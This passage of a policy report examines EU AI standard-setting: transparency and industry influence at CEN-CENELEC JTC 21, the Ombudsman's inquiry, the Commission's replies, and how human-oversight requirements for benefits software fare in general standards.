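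BSI's workshops on contestability come closest to the subject of human judgment. BSI asked technical specialists, academics and consumer rights experts how people could challenge an AI system that shows bias or produces bad outcomes. *Practical progress with AI* (2025) reports that participants saw promise in building a standard feedback tool into every AI system, provided that questions of cost, accessibility, liability and how to settle complaints were resolved. BSI planned a second phase to examine who may contest what, and where people should be involved, in fields such as healthcare and education. It named no standard resulting from the workshops. Splitting the question by field seems sensible, since reviewing a disputed diagnosis takes different expertise from reviewing a student's disputed mark.

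### Who decides what goes into the standard

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public can't see who its members work for. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observes that the committee has to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about how much safety and protection of rights is appropriate.

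The Commission answered that companies' central role is reasonable because drafting standards takes technical expertise and companies are the main users of the result. It also cited a survey of JTC 21 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. According to the JTC 21 newsletter, 146 of 195 eligible participants replied, and the sample may not be representative. If the figure describes only those who replied, and the other 49 all worked for industry, the share could be as low as 38%. The answers were self-reported, and the Commission can't check them because the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A head count also doesn't measure who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting.

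Trade unions and consumer groups have some influence. ETUC has chaired the committee's group on inclusiveness since 2023, the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the association for small businesses chairs the group responsible for the risk management and quality standards. The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC required "effective participation" by relevant stakeholders, as CEN and CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization ‘Inclusiveness’ Newsletter* notes. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU and ETUC €366,000, but these grants have to cover their work on standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still hold such organisations back.

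On openness, CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate on a standard, but that every draft goes to a public enquiry. They also said they had informed the public about AI standards more than is customary, through a website and a newsletter. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Commission replied that the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, because a text becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

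In April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote that the Commission had clarified its role and its efforts at inclusion, but that transparency remained unresolved. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that the Court has not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency at the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

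The Commission had earlier rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, partly because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a good reason not to copy the ban, but it doesn't justify concealing who employs the experts, since the committee could publish affiliations without excluding anyone.

Even a fully open committee might be the wrong place for some decisions. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a two-track proposal from Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, who have both taken part in AI standard-setting. Standards bodies would continue to write standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. Where the interests of the public and the provider conflict, or the subject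 is politically disputed, the European Commission would preside over a more public process for drafting "common specifications", which the AI Act already allows it to issue.

Human oversight falls partly in each track. How quickly a stop button must work is mostly an engineering question, but limiting how many wrong refusals a benefits office may let through means weighing the money a stricter limit costs against the harm to people left without rent. A committee could specify how to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, and an elected body could set the minimum. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the standards proved inadequate. It also pointed to existing safeguards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, it assesses each standard before citing it, and afterwards the European Parliament or a member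 state can object. But these safeguards only test whether a standard satisfies the law, and the law doesn't set an acceptable number of errors.

caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* reports that the Commission has proposed revising the law on standardisation. The revision would strengthen the duty to include civil society, academics and small firms, add transparency requirements, and give free access to standards that support EU law. It would also cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. Speed and participation could conflict, because a trade union with one expert may only catch up in the last two years of drafting.

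### From one office to every sector

A standard for all sectors can't include the office's 15 minutes per file, so it needs a general clause instead. The clauses in the second column below are illustrations and do not come from the European draft.

| The office's requirement | A general clause | What it loses | What a standard for benefits software could restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 28 cases per reviewer per day | The provider states the caseload it assumed in its tests | The limit, and the duty to hire enough people | A method for timing reviewers who aren't being hurried |
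| The screen shows the claimant's own statement | The screen shows the information needed for oversight | Which document matters | The claimant's statement, by name |
| Reviewers catch 90% of planted wrong refusals | The provider tests for automation bias | The kinds of error and the pass mark | A shared collection of refusals that tribunals overturned |
| Reviewers may pay claims as well as refuse them | The system has an override function | The authority to use it | The grade of official who has that authority |

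Generality explains only some of the losses. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers the AI Act's articles on the design of high-risk systems, the provider's quality management and conformity assessment, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. The Commission also assesses standards against a checklist under which requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This can't be an absolute rule, since the Commission accepted EN 18286, on providers' quality management, and the oversight draft has a heading on the competence of biometric reviewers. Still, a harmonised standard is unlikely to cover a city's staffing, although staffing may matter more than anything the system displays.

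The checklist also calls for tests that others can reproduce. Any laboratory can check the office's requirement that no refusal leaves the system without a reviewer's decision. The monthly reading of 50 reasons by a senior caseworker is harder to reproduce, because two senior caseworkers may disagree. A committee that follows the checklist closely will tend to keep the procedural parts of the office's requirement and drop the monthly reading, which is the only part that examines the quality of the reviewers' judgment.

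A standard for benefits software could restore much of this detail if caseworkers and claimants helped to write it. It could list the decisions a person must make, such as whether a claimant lives alone, and the documents relevant to each. But it should probably specify how to work out the right caseload rather than set a fixed number. An office in a university town, where flatmates change often, will see more disputed households than one in a village, so each office has to time its own reviewers on its own files.
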